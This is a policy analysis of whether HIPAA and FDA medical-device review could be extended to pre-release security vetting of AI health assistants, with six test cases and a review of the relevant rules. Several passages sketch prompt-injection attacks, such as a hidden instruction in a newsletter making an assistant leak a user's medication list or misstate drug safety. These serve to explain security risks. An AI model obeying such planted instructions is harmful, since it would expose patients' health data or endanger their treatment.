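# Could HIPAA and FDA device review be extended to security vetting of general-purpose AI health assistants?

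## AI health assistants and the two laws in question

An AI health assistant is a general-purpose AI system, or a product built directly on one, that answers people's questions about their own health or helps clinicians care for patients. It runs on a foundation model, a large AI model trained for many uses, so the same model that explains a blood test can also write code. In the United States, two federal regimes come closest to governing these assistants. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the basis for privacy and security rules that bind certain holders of health data. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before their makers may sell them. Both regimes already contain security requirements, so they are the obvious candidates for a mandatory check, before public release, on how well health assistants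 resist attack.

### The products

OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all launched health products in January 2026, starting with OpenAI on January 7. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate area inside ChatGPT for health questions. A small group of early users could connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask how their cholesterol was trending or what to raise at an appointment. The area kept its own memory, and OpenAI promised that health information would never enter a user's other chats.

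By July OpenAI had removed most of that separation. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that on July 23 the company began opening the feature to all logged-in US users aged 18 and over, on free and paid plans. Early users had held more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside the dedicated area, so OpenAI now lets ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation if the user agrees, either each time or through standing access. For example, ChatGPT can take a food allergy in the medical file into account when answering a question about restaurants. This is convenient, but it also raises a concern because the chatbot can access medical records while doing unrelated tasks.

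Anthropic followed with Claude for Healthcare on January 11, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features*. Anthropic aimed the product mainly at hospitals, insurers and health start-ups. Its connectors let the company's model, Claude, pull information from other systems, such as Medicare's coverage database and the standard list of diagnosis codes. An insurer can have Claude compare a patient's records with the coverage criteria for a treatment and propose a decision. A start-up can build its own product on the model, for instance to write up consultations or support clinical decisions. Anthropic also let paying US subscribers link their own lab results and health records and ask for a plain-language summary.

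Amazon's assistant, Health AI, is connected to One Medical, the primary care chain that Amazon owns. It launched in One Medical's app in January and started to reach Amazon's other customers on March 11, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon expands Agentic AI health assistant access, gives Prime perks* (2026). Amazon says that, with the user's permission, Health AI uses their medical history from the nationwide exchange through which providers share records. It can book appointments, and it sends prescription renewal requests to a One Medical clinician.

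The newest products do clerical work as well as answer questions. On November 16, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* introduced computer-use agents, which operate other software by clicking and typing. Landi (2026), in *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents*, reports that the companies are applying them to tasks such as referrals and prior authorisations, the approvals insurers require before paying for a treatment. The agents can navigate patient record systems and insurers' portals. Kayser (2026), in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, reports that Amazon's cloud division announced in the same week that its phone agents could manage routine patient calls on their own, including prescription requests.

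People can ask a chatbot about a rash without any of this, and many do. OpenAI put the number of people asking health questions at over 230 million a week in January and more than 300 million in July. Its paper *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported more than 40 million people a day with health care questions. These are the company's own worldwide figures, and the weekly ones include wellness as well as illness.

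Surveys of American adults are narrower but probably more useful for a question of US law. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 34% of adults said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. In a May poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 29% of adults reported using AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

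Many of these people also share medical documents. An earlier poll by KFF (2026), from February and March, found that 13% of all adults, or roughly 35 million people, had put personal medical information, such as test results or doctor's notes, into an AI tool. That was months before OpenAI let users nationwide connect their medical records. In the same poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, as were 65% of those who had entered their own.

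### The two laws

Congress passed HIPAA in 1996, largely to help people keep health insurance between jobs and to standardise electronic billing. The Department of Health and Human Services then wrote the Privacy, Security and Breach Notification Rules under it. Whether those rules cover a cholesterol result, for example, depends more on who holds it than on what it reveals. The rules apply to health plans, billing clearinghouses, most doctors and hospitals, and the companies that handle patient data on their behalf.

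The FDA's authority applies to products, and under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act even software alone can be a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA judges that intention from the maker's claims, the product's design and other evidence, so the maker's wording matters a good deal. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January, it said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

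Congress did not write either law with general-purpose AI models in mind. A hospital's record system has an identifiable owner with known duties, and an infusion pump has one function. A general-purpose model can be used for many purposes and takes in whatever its users paste into it. The same model can serve a parent at home and a hospital ward under different contracts and with different marketing, but its security vulnerabilities are much the same in both settings.

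### Privacy, safety and security

People who ask whether a health assistant is "safe" may be asking whether it protects privacy, gives sound advice, or resists attackers, and the answers can differ for the same product.

Privacy is about who may use the data and for what purpose. Amazon says it does not use protected health information from One Medical or its pharmacy to market general merchandise in its store. It does train Health AI's models on patterns in what patients ask, without using directly identifying information. Some patients would object to that even if nobody had ever broken into Amazon's systems and every answer had been correct.

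Safety concerns whether the advice is sound when nobody is attacking the system. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI on July 22, 2026, the day before the nationwide launch. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) reports his allegations that ChatGPT described his dizziness and blood pressure swings as "not something dangerous", that he put off treatment for roughly six weeks, and that a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, nearly killed him. If these allegations are accurate, the advice was dangerous even without an attacker.

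Security is about whether an attacker can steal the data or corrupt the advice. Suppose a woman has connected her medical records and email to a chatbot and asks it to summarise a newsletter. The newsletter contains a hidden instruction to send her medication list to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, an attack in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow the attacker's instructions. A hidden instruction could also make the model describe a dangerous combination of drugs as harmless. OpenAI says that before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose health information, extra safeguards check that the sharing matches the user's request. The company tests those safeguards with red-team exercises, which are staged attacks on its own product.

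A security failure can harm privacy, as when records are stolen, or safety, as when a dose is corrupted. But security needs different tests. OpenAI worked with more than 260 physicians, who gave feedback on model outputs over 600,000 times, and it scores its models against standards that physicians wrote. This kind of work can show whether a model sends a patient with worrying symptoms to a doctor quickly enough, but it gives little idea of what the model will do when someone has tampered with the discharge letter that the patient uploads.

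### What security vetting means

Security vetting is a pre-release review of how well a system resists attack and protects data, done or checked by someone other than its maker. Physicians tested Health in ChatGPT extensively before it came out, but they were measuring the quality and safety of its answers. Amazon's clinical team ran Health AI through a wide range of synthetic conversations before launch, covering clinical safety, emergencies and compliance. Both were safety reviews run by the makers, so neither was security vetting. OpenAI's red-team exercises do address attackers, but the announcement doesn't mention anyone outside the company checking the results.

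In the companies' own accounts, the closest match to an outside security check before release is one that OpenAI carries out on other firms' apps. OpenAI said in January that any outside app that wanted a place in ChatGPT Health had to meet its privacy and security requirements and go through an additional security review first. The announcement describes no such outside check for ChatGPT itself. The Winters lawsuit seeks something similar, a halt to Health in ChatGPT until independent auditors verify that it is safe, SiliconANGLE reports. Because the case is largely about bad advice, the auditors might well conduct a safety review without trying to break into the system.

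Unlike vetting, monitoring starts once people are using the product. Health AI has what Amazon calls auditor agents, which review conversations in real time, and sentinel agents, which watch over the whole system, and cases can be passed to a human clinician. Monitoring can catch attacks that nobody had thought of at launch, which a review before release cannot do. But records may already have leaked by the time it raises an alarm, and a patient cannot replace a leaked diagnosis the way a bank replaces a card number. Vetting can force a redesign before any patient's data is at risk.

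Vetting also becomes outdated as products change. A reviewer who examined ChatGPT Health in January would have studied an isolated area with its own memory. By July, ChatGPT could use the records in any chat, and connected plugins could send information out. The January findings would have been of little use in judging the July product. A vetting scheme for software that changes this quickly needs a rule about which changes require another review, and writing that rule may be harder than designing the first review.

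### Six test cases

Six cases cover most current uses of these systems. All six could use the same underlying model, but they differ in who uses it, whose data it handles, and how much human judgement is applied to its output before it affects a patient.

1. An ordinary chatbot, asked about chest pain. The user has connected no records and bought no health product. They type in their symptoms and ask whether to go to hospital. KFF found that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other provider, so for a large minority the chatbot may have had the last word. An attacker has little to steal here beyond the conversation itself, but could still distort the answer through a web page that the chatbot reads.

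2. A consumer health product connected to the user's records. Health in ChatGPT, the record connections in Claude and Amazon's Health AI all belong here. Years of diagnoses, prescriptions and lab results become available through one account, which makes the account worth attacking.

3. The same model drafting notes in a hospital under a HIPAA contract. The contract is a business associate agreement, which HIPAA requires when an outside company handles patient data on a hospital's behalf; OpenAI offers one to organisations that build its models into their own systems. A clinician reads each note before signing it. Referral letters and patients' messages may also pass through the model, and outsiders write those.

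4. The same model recommending a diagnosis to a doctor. The hospital, the contract and the data are as in case 3, but the output is now an opinion about what is wrong with the patient. A busy doctor may lean on it, so an attacker who could influence it would have some influence over treatment.

5. A start-up's treatment-advice app for patients, built on a rented model. The start-up designs the app and writes the model's instructions. A much larger developer supplies the model over the internet and may update it. A weakness could lie in either company's part, and the start-up has little means of inspecting the model it rents.

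6. An agent that renews prescriptions or adjusts insulin doses. It acts without waiting for a clinician to approve each step. Health AI stops short of this, since Amazon has it send renewal requests to a human provider. Without that human, a successful attack could change which drug a patient takes, or how much of it.

Real products span more than one case. Claude for Healthcare, for example, has uses in cases 2, 3 and 5. The line between cases 3 and 4 is even easier to cross, because a doctor using a model to draft a note can also ask it for a diagnosis without installing new software or signing a new contract.

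## Whom HIPAA covers and what security it demands

HIPAA protects the information exchanged when a doctor asks a hospital's AI system about a patient's blood test, but usually not when the patient asks the same model the same question at home. Whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the data and on whose behalf, which three definitions in the regulations largely settle.

### Covered entities, business associates and protected health information

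The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) applies the HIPAA rules to "covered entities": health plans, health care clearinghouses (which convert billing data from one format to another), and health care providers who send health information electronically in connection with certain transactions. These transactions are mostly administrative, such as claiming payment from an insurer or checking whether a patient has cover. Nearly every hospital makes them, but a therapist who takes only cash and never deals electronically with an insurer can practise outside HIPAA.

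A business associate is an outside company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits patient data on a covered entity's behalf. The current definition, in the eCFR's *§ 160.103 Definitions*, includes subcontractors. If a hospital hires a start-up to draft clinical notes, and the start-up sends the text to a model that OpenAI runs, the start-up and OpenAI are both business associates. The hospital needs a contract with the start-up, and the start-up needs one with OpenAI.

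Protected health information is, broadly, identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care that a provider, plan, clearinghouse or employer created or received. A name attached to an appointment at a cancer clinic qualifies. The definition has a few exclusions, including the employment records a hospital keeps on its own staff. In practice, HIPAA's duties apply only while a covered entity or business associate has the information.

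This design dates from the 1996 Act, in which privacy was to some extent a secondary aim (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Act's billing standards applied to the organisations that send and pay bills, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could write privacy rules only for those organisations. When commenters raised this limit, HHS agreed that many other entities use identifiable health information but said that its jurisdiction did not extend to them (response reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations*). According to the HHS page *Covered Entities and Business Associates*, an organisation that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate does not have to comply.

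HIPAA can apply to only part of a company. A supermarket chain with pharmacies can declare itself a hybrid entity, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 164.105 Organizational requirements* (2020), most of the rules then apply only to its health care component. The pharmacy's record of a customer's insulin is protected health information, but the grocery side's record of the same customer's sugar-free biscuits is not. Similarly, an AI company that opened a clinic would not necessarily bring its chatbot under HIPAA.

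### A lab result on its way to a chatbot

Suppose a hospital laboratory measures a patient's HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over about three months, and gets 8.2%, a result in the diabetic range. The hospital is a covered entity, so the result is protected health information as soon as the laboratory records it. The hospital may use the result for treatment and billing without asking the patient. It must keep the result secure and have a business associate contract with any outside company that hosts its record system.

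The patient then opens a consumer assistant, chooses to connect her records, and signs in to the hospital's portal to approve the transfer. She has a legal right to a copy of her records, and HHS strengthened that right in November 2026. Covered entities will have 15 calendar days to respond instead of 30, with one possible extension (Pennic, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, 2026). The new rule also defines a "personal health application" as an app that the consumer directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. The right of access will expressly include delivery to such an app whenever the organisation can produce the records in that form (Health Data Management, *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps*, 2026). The rule takes effect on January 19, 2027 (GAO, Congress's audit office, *Department of Health and Human Services*). Covered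 entities then have 180 days, until mid-July, to comply.

According to HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*, HHS regards a hospital's refusal to send a patient's records to an app as a violation unless the connection would endanger the hospital's own systems. If a hospital suspects that an assistant would hand the records to anyone who hid the right instruction in a newsletter, it can warn the patient, but she decides whether to send them. So HIPAA requires no security check on the receiving app and also stops the hospital from requiring its own to protect the patient.

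HIPAA's protection ends when the AI company receives its copy, because the company is not a covered entity and is acting for the patient rather than for the hospital. The hospital's original remains protected. If a thief takes the original, the hospital generally has to notify the patient under HIPAA's Breach Notification Rule, but any duty to tell her about a theft of the AI company's copy comes from other law. The company's privacy policy, consumer protection law and state law govern what it may do with the result. If the assistant passes the result to a diet app, the app's own policy matters too. If the patient gives the assistant's summary to a new doctor who files it, the filed copy is protected health information under HIPAA.

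If the hospital had supplied the assistant, HIPAA would still have applied to the result in the chat, because the definition of a business associate expressly includes a company that offers personal health records to patients on behalf of a covered entity. Health Data Management points out that one technology company can offer both services that HIPAA covers and services that it doesn't. The chat windows may look alike, and patients may not be able to tell which kind they are using. A pending Senate bill would have required health apps to tell users when HIPAA does not protect their data, but a committee removed that provision in August, according to *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, a post by the health-data software company Sahha.

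There are good reasons to let records move like this. Kristen Valdes, who runs the health-data company b.well Connected Health, told a conference in November that she had navigated more than 40 patient portals for her daughter, who has a rare disease. An app that gathers a patient's records in one place would spare families much of that work. It would also hold a fuller record than any single hospital does, and HIPAA would not cover that record.

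### The Security Rule

The Security Rule, which HHS issued in 2003, is the main source of security duties for organisations that HIPAA covers. It applies to electronic protected health information. Covered entities and business associates must preserve the data's confidentiality, its integrity (nobody may alter or destroy it without authority) and its availability to those who need it. They must also guard against threats they can reasonably anticipate.

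HIPAA's Security Rule first requires a risk analysis, an "accurate and thorough" assessment of the risks to the patient data an organisation holds. A hospital that wants a model to draft notes would trace patient data from the record system to the developer's servers, perhaps into logs there, and back into the chart. At each point it would ask how an attacker might get in, for example by stealing a doctor's password or by hiding instructions in a referral letter that the model reads. The rule doesn't name the second attack, known as prompt injection, but it is now so well known that a hospital would struggle to call it unforeseeable. The hospital must then reduce the risks it has found to a reasonable level.

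The rule then lists safeguards in three groups:

- Administrative safeguards concern people and procedures. The organisation must put someone in charge of security, train its staff, limit who has access, plan for emergencies and respond to incidents.
- Physical safeguards concern buildings and equipment, including what happens to the data on a computer that the hospital throws away.
- Technical safeguards are controls in the software, such as individual logins, logs of activity, checks that nobody has tampered with data, and protection for data in transit.

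Many of these requirements are flexible. The rule marks some measures as "required" and others, including encryption, as "addressable". An organisation can decline an addressable measure if it documents why the measure is not reasonable for it and adopts a suitable alternative where there is one. Organisations may also take their size and the cost into account. Some flexibility was probably unavoidable because HHS wrote one rule for both solo dentists and national insurers, but two hospitals could therefore assess the same AI product, reach different conclusions and both comply.

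Organisations must also evaluate their security periodically, and again when their operations or surroundings change. Replacing a note-drafting model with an agent that clicks through patient records would surely count as such a change. A major update to the model might also count, although a hospital that rents the model over the internet may not learn exactly what the developer changed. The hospital's own staff can do the evaluation, and nobody has to send the result to HHS.

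The contract extends these duties to the supplier, or "business associate". It must set out what the supplier has been hired to do and require it to protect the data, report security incidents, bind its subcontractors to the same terms and, where feasible, return or destroy the data when the contract ends. HHS can penalise the supplier directly for many failures. The hospital must obtain written assurances, but HIPAA does not require it to test the supplier's system by attacking it or to see the results of anyone else's tests.

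A diligent hospital's risk analysis partly resembles security vetting, because the hospital did not make the model and should examine its risks before using it with patients. But the developer has already released the product by then. The hospital studies its own use of the model, often relying on documents the developer chose to share, and no regulation sets a standard the model must meet. A large academic hospital may have specialists who can test the model with prompt injections, but a rural clinic probably accepts the contract without such testing.

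HHS does not certify products as HIPAA compliant or accept private certificates as proof of compliance. A supplier that advertises an AI tool as "HIPAA compliant" is describing its own controls and, usually, its willingness to sign a business associate agreement.

Enforcement mostly begins with a complaint or a breach, though the fear of a penalty gives organisations a reason to take security seriously beforehand. In June 2026, for example, HHS (2026) announced a settlement with the employee benefit plans of Spencer Gifts, a chain of novelty shops, after a ransomware investigation. A health plan for the shops' staff is a covered entity even though the shops themselves are not. HHS's Office for Civil Rights can also audit organisations unprompted, but it audits those already in operation and does not approve products before their release.

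### The stalled revision

HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule in January 2025. *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027* (Bourque, 2026) attributes the proposal to a substantial rise between 2018 and 2023 in breaches affecting 500 or more people. The proposal would remove most of the distinction between required and addressable measures. With limited exceptions, organisations would have to encrypt patient data and use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. They would also have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of how data moves through it, scan for weaknesses every six months, and run a penetration test, a staged attack on their own systems, every year.

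The proposal would also require each business associate to give its customers yearly written verification, backed by an expert's analysis of its systems, that it has the required technical safeguards in place. An AI developer with hospital customers would therefore have to do much more than sign a contract.

Some of the proposed wording is imprecise. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), from a trade group for makers of electronic health records, objects that the proposal would require encryption to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards" and passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming the standards or the sources. Open wording lets a rule keep up with technology, but it leaves companies unsure what an investigator will accept. Rules for testing AI models would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse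 because attacks on models change faster than encryption standards.

The proposed changes to the Security Rule are not yet law. In late 2025 HHS still planned to finish the rule in May 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2025), but the government's regulatory agenda now lists it as a "long-term action" projected for July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). That date is a planning estimate, as Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes, and the existing rule stays in force meanwhile. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. More than 100 hospital and provider groups asked it to withdraw the proposal as too costly and rigid for smaller providers, according to ElderLawAnswers' *How AI Is Changing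 the Privacy of Your Health Records*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) interprets the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finalise at least part of the proposal.

If HHS adopted the whole proposal, hospitals and their AI suppliers would have to test their security far more often. But they would be testing systems already in use, and could do so with their own qualified staff. Consumer assistants would remain outside the rule. On the present timetable, HHS hopes to finish the security rule in the same month that hospitals must be ready to send records to patients' apps under the new access rule.

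### The six cases under HIPAA

| Case | Does HIPAA apply? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary chatbot, asked about chest pain | No | The AI company deals directly with the user |
| 2. Consumer product connected to records | No for Health in ChatGPT and Claude's consumer plans; probably in part for Amazon's Health AI | Whether the assistant acts for a provider, such as One Medical |
| 3. Model drafting notes in a hospital | Yes | The developer handles patient data for a covered entity |
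| 4. Model recommending a diagnosis to a doctor | Yes, on the same terms as case 3 | The purpose of the output makes no difference |
| 5. Start-up's treatment-advice app | It depends | Whether the start-up is a provider that bills electronically, or works for a covered entity |
| 6. Agent that renews prescriptions or adjusts insulin | It depends | Whether a covered entity or the patient deploys it |

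HIPAA applies to OpenAI when a hospital uses its models under a business associate agreement, but not when the hospital's patients use them through ordinary accounts. If a researcher found that a hidden instruction could make the model reveal health records, the Security Rule would require OpenAI and the hospital to manage that risk in the hospital version. If records leaked, OpenAI would normally have to tell the hospital, and the hospital would have to tell its patients. HIPAA would require nothing for the same flaw in the consumer version.

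A vetting requirement written into HIPAA would therefore directly cover only the hospital version. Consumers might benefit indirectly, because a developer that fixes a flaw for hospitals has little reason to leave it in the consumer version. But a hospital may turn off web browsing, outside plugins and long-term memory, which a consumer is likely to leave on. Attackers can exploit these features, so a clean result for the hospital version would be only limited evidence that the consumer version is secure.

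Which account someone uses also matters under HIPAA. A doctor who pastes a patient's letter into a personal chatbot account, with no agreement in place, has probably disclosed protected health information unlawfully. The text is now on a system the hospital has not assessed, and the hospital may never find out.

In case 5, whether HIPAA applies depends on the start-up's business model. If the start-up employs clinicians and bills insurers electronically, it is a covered entity, and the developer of the model it rents becomes its business associate. If it sells subscriptions directly to patients, and neither bills insurers nor works for anyone who does, HIPAA does not apply to it or to the developer, even if the treatment advice is identical.

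Cases 4 and 6 show a different limit. HIPAA protects health data, but an attacker may instead want to corrupt a decision. A hidden instruction could make a model recommend the wrong drug without the attacker stealing or altering any stored record. Once the recommendation enters the chart, the hospital could have an integrity problem under the Security Rule, but the rule has no test for whether a recommendation is medically sound. If a hospital used an insulin agent, HIPAA would require controls on who can log in and change an order, but it would not determine whether the agent should change doses without a clinician's approval. The FDA handles such questions if the software counts as a medical device.

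### The law outside HIPAA

In 2009, Congress directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to write a Health Breach Notification Rule for companies that stored people's health records but were not subject to HIPAA. The FTC defines a personal health record as an electronic record of identifiable health information that can draw on multiple sources and that is managed, shared and controlled by or primarily for the individual. Vendors of these records must tell users, the FTC and sometimes the media about a breach of unsecured information, or face civil penalties.

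In *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021), the FTC acknowledged that it had never enforced the rule, which was then more than a decade old, and warned app developers that the rule covered them. An app was covered, for example, if it took information from the user and could sync with a fitness tracker. The FTC brought its first enforcement case in 2023, against GoodRx, a prescription discount company that had shared users' health information with advertisers.

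The FTC wrote this broader reading into its Health Breach Notification Rule in 2024. The amendments clarified that the rule applies to health apps and similar technologies outside HIPAA, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024). Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps* explains that an app now needs only the "technical capacity" to draw on several sources, even if the user never turns that feature on.

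Health in ChatGPT appears to fit the definition clearly, because it can combine hospital records with Apple Health data and whatever the user types. It is less clear whether the ordinary chatbot in case 1 fits. Since July, any adult US user of ChatGPT has been able to connect medical records, so under the "technical capacity" test a conversation about chest pain might count as part of a personal health record even if the user hasn't connected any. This is an inference from the wording, and a court might well think it stretches a rule for health apps too far.

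The FTC also considers it a breach when an app discloses sensitive health information without the user's authorisation, even if no hacker was involved. If a prompt injection made an assistant send a user's medication list to a stranger, the company would very likely have to notify the user. The notice would be useful, but it would come too late to prevent the disclosure.

The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices by most companies, whether or not they handle health data. If an AI company tells users that its safeguards prevent unauthorised sharing and they don't work as described, the FTC can sue for deception. It has also treated careless security as unfair even when a company made no promises about it. Its settlements in such cases often require outside assessments of the company's security every two years for up to 20 years. These assessments are the closest federal consumer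 law comes to independent security review, and they usually happen only after the FTC has taken action against a company.

Some states protect consumer health information that HIPAA does not cover. Under Washington's 2023 My Health My Data Act, a company needs consent to collect such data beyond what it needs to provide the service the person asked for, and separate consent to share it. Consumers can have their data deleted. They can also sue over violations, which HIPAA does not allow. The company's security must meet a reasonable standard of care for its industry. Nevada has a similar law, but without the right to sue.

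"Reasonable care" in Washington could come to include testing for prompt injection, if most careful developers do it. A court would probably decide that after a leak, when reviewing what the company had done. The Act does not require a company to show its tests to anyone before launch.

None of these laws requires an outsider to test a health assistant's security before release. California comes closest, with regulations that took effect in January 2026. They will require many larger companies to have their cybersecurity audited every year by an independent auditor, who may be an employee. The largest must certify their first audit by April 2028. The regulations also require a company to assess the privacy risks in writing before it starts certain uses of sensitive data, which can include health information. But the company does that assessment itself, and the auditor examines its whole security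 programme, so a new assistant could reach the public before any auditor had looked at it.

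## When health software counts as a medical device

The FDA can require a company to submit evidence before a product goes on sale. HIPAA and consumer protection law contain no such requirement. For devices that can connect to the internet, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires companies to include evidence about cybersecurity. But the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency has authority only over software functions that meet the Act's definition of a device. If a health assistant falls outside that definition, the FDA cannot require evidence of how well it resists prompt injection, however many people use it.

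### The definition, phrase by phrase

Section 201(h) begins with a list of objects: an instrument, apparatus, implement, machine, contrivance, implant "or other similar or related article". Software is not on the list, but the FDA has treated some of it as a device for decades. FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019) traces the practice to a 1989 draft policy, which the agency withdrew in 2005 because medical software had become too varied for that policy. Congress in effect accepted the practice in 2016 when it excluded certain software functions from the definition, which would have been unnecessary if software could never be a device.

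The definition also covers "any component, part, or accessory". If a start-up builds a treatment app on a model licensed from another company, the model looks a lot like a component of the app. The model's developer would probably argue that it supplies the same model to law firms and game studios and never intended it as a medical part. The FDA seems to lean toward the developer's view. Its 2025 briefing paper for outside advisers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, mentions products that rely on foundation models that "may not themselves be medical devices".

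An article is a medical device if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. "Other conditions" includes pregnancy, so pregnancy tests qualify. The words "for use in" also cover articles that only contribute to a diagnosis, such as thermometers. A chatbot that lists four possible causes of a headache and leaves the choice to the user could therefore qualify, as could one that names a single cause.

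A product can also qualify if its maker intends it to affect the structure or a function of the body, as with an AI agent that changes insulin doses. The definition excludes products that work mainly through chemical action in the body, which are usually drugs. It also excludes the software functions that Congress exempted in 2016.

The law classifies software by individual "functions", so one product can contain some that are devices and others that are not. ChatGPT's help with a cover letter is not a device function, whether or not its answers about chest pain are.

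The definition does not mention how dangerous a product is or what technology it uses. According to the FDA briefing paper, generative AI products, like other software, range from those outside the agency's authority to those it focuses on. The Congressional Research Service reports that in March 2026 the agency gave RecovryAI's AI application for patients a "breakthrough" designation, which offers promising devices faster review. Such software can therefore be a device, but it is harder to say what its maker has to intend for it to count as one.

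### How the FDA infers intention

21 CFR 801.4 defines a product's intended uses by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling (eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021)). Courts have interpreted this as what a reasonable person would conclude from the evidence. This standard keeps a company from avoiding regulation simply by denying a medical purpose.

The evidence can include advertisements, claims on the label, spoken or written statements by the company's representatives, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. When the FDA explained the current wording in the Federal Register (2021), it gave the example of a device called "CardioCalm", which implies an effect on the heart. Another example was a stent, a tube that holds a vessel or duct open, whose size suits a different use from the one its maker claims.

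Disclaimers usually failed to protect sellers in the cases the FDA collected there. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic drugs as incense and potpourri marked "not for human consumption". A jury convicted the defendants, who knew their customers were taking the products as drugs. Another seller offered the active ingredients of Viagra and Cialis "for research only" and lost on every count. In a Puerto Rico case, a manufacturer denied that it meant its latex gloves for medical procedures. The court held that the gloves were devices, partly because the only customer, the US government, bought them solely for medical use.

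The Supreme Court has not settled whether a product's intended use depends on the company's claims about it. The majority left that question open in its 2000 decision on whether the FDA could regulate tobacco, while four dissenting justices would have accepted the FDA's broader view that other evidence can also count. Lower courts have mostly accepted that view, and the FDA says very few, if any, have refused to consider evidence merely because it was not promotional.

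### What the 2021 amendment says about knowledge

Before 2021, the regulation required a maker to supply adequate labelling for an unadvertised use if it knew people were using its product that way. Manufacturers worried that merely hearing about a doctor's unusual practice could put them in breach of the law. The FDA tried to replace the sentence containing this requirement in 2017, but industry groups objected to the new wording and it never took effect. The 2021 amendment deleted the sentence and limited how the agency may use a maker's knowledge of such uses.

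Under that limit, the FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using its device that way. For example, if a company sells a stent cleared for bile ducts and learns that surgeons are putting it in arteries, that knowledge alone does not give the stent a new intended use, but it might if the stent also has a coating designed for arteries. One commenter asked the FDA to delete "solely" because it implied that knowledge could still count alongside other evidence. The FDA kept the word and confirmed that it could.

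The limit protects only devices that the FDA has already approved, cleared or otherwise authorised, or has exempted from premarket notification. A footnote in the Federal Register confirms that the position "does not apply to products that are not already legally marketed as medical products". The limit also covers only use by health care providers. An ordinary chatbot meets neither condition, since it has no medical authorisation and the people asking it about their symptoms are mostly patients. OpenAI therefore cannot rely on the 2021 amendment to make its knowledge of 300 million weekly health users irrelevant.

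That doesn't make knowledge of a use sufficient to establish intent. Under the regulation, a known use "may" show intent, and the FDA says a single piece of evidence is sometimes enough and sometimes not. The older cases are also hard to apply to chatbots. The glove maker's customer had no other use for the gloves, and hardly anyone bought the Duluth incense for its smell, but people also use chatbots for homework, recipes and code. A court would have to decide whether a use can be "intended" when a huge number of people use the product that way but it is only one use among many. None of the decisions described above settles that question.

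### What Congress excluded in 2016

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o), which removes five kinds of software function from the definition of a device. Three of the five are administrative support for a health care facility, electronic patient records, and the transfer, storage or display of certain data and results. OpenAI's computer-use agents probably count as administrative support when a hospital uses them to fill in an insurer's forms.

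The definition of a medical device also excludes software that its maker intends for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, provided the software is unrelated to diagnosing, curing, mitigating, preventing or treating a disease or condition. A chatbot that plans a runner's training week clearly qualifies, but the exclusion does not cover the same chatbot answering the runner's question about chest pain.

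The last exclusion is for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about a patient's care. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, and a function must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
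3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The word "professional" matters most for health assistants. The FDA uses it for people with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care, and it states that software functions giving recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". The exclusion therefore cannot cover a model that suggests migraine treatments to a patient, even if it would cover the same suggestions, in the same words, to a neurologist.

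Device law is more likely to cover the consumer version of a model than the hospital version. This is roughly the reverse of HIPAA, which covers the hospital version but usually not the consumer one.

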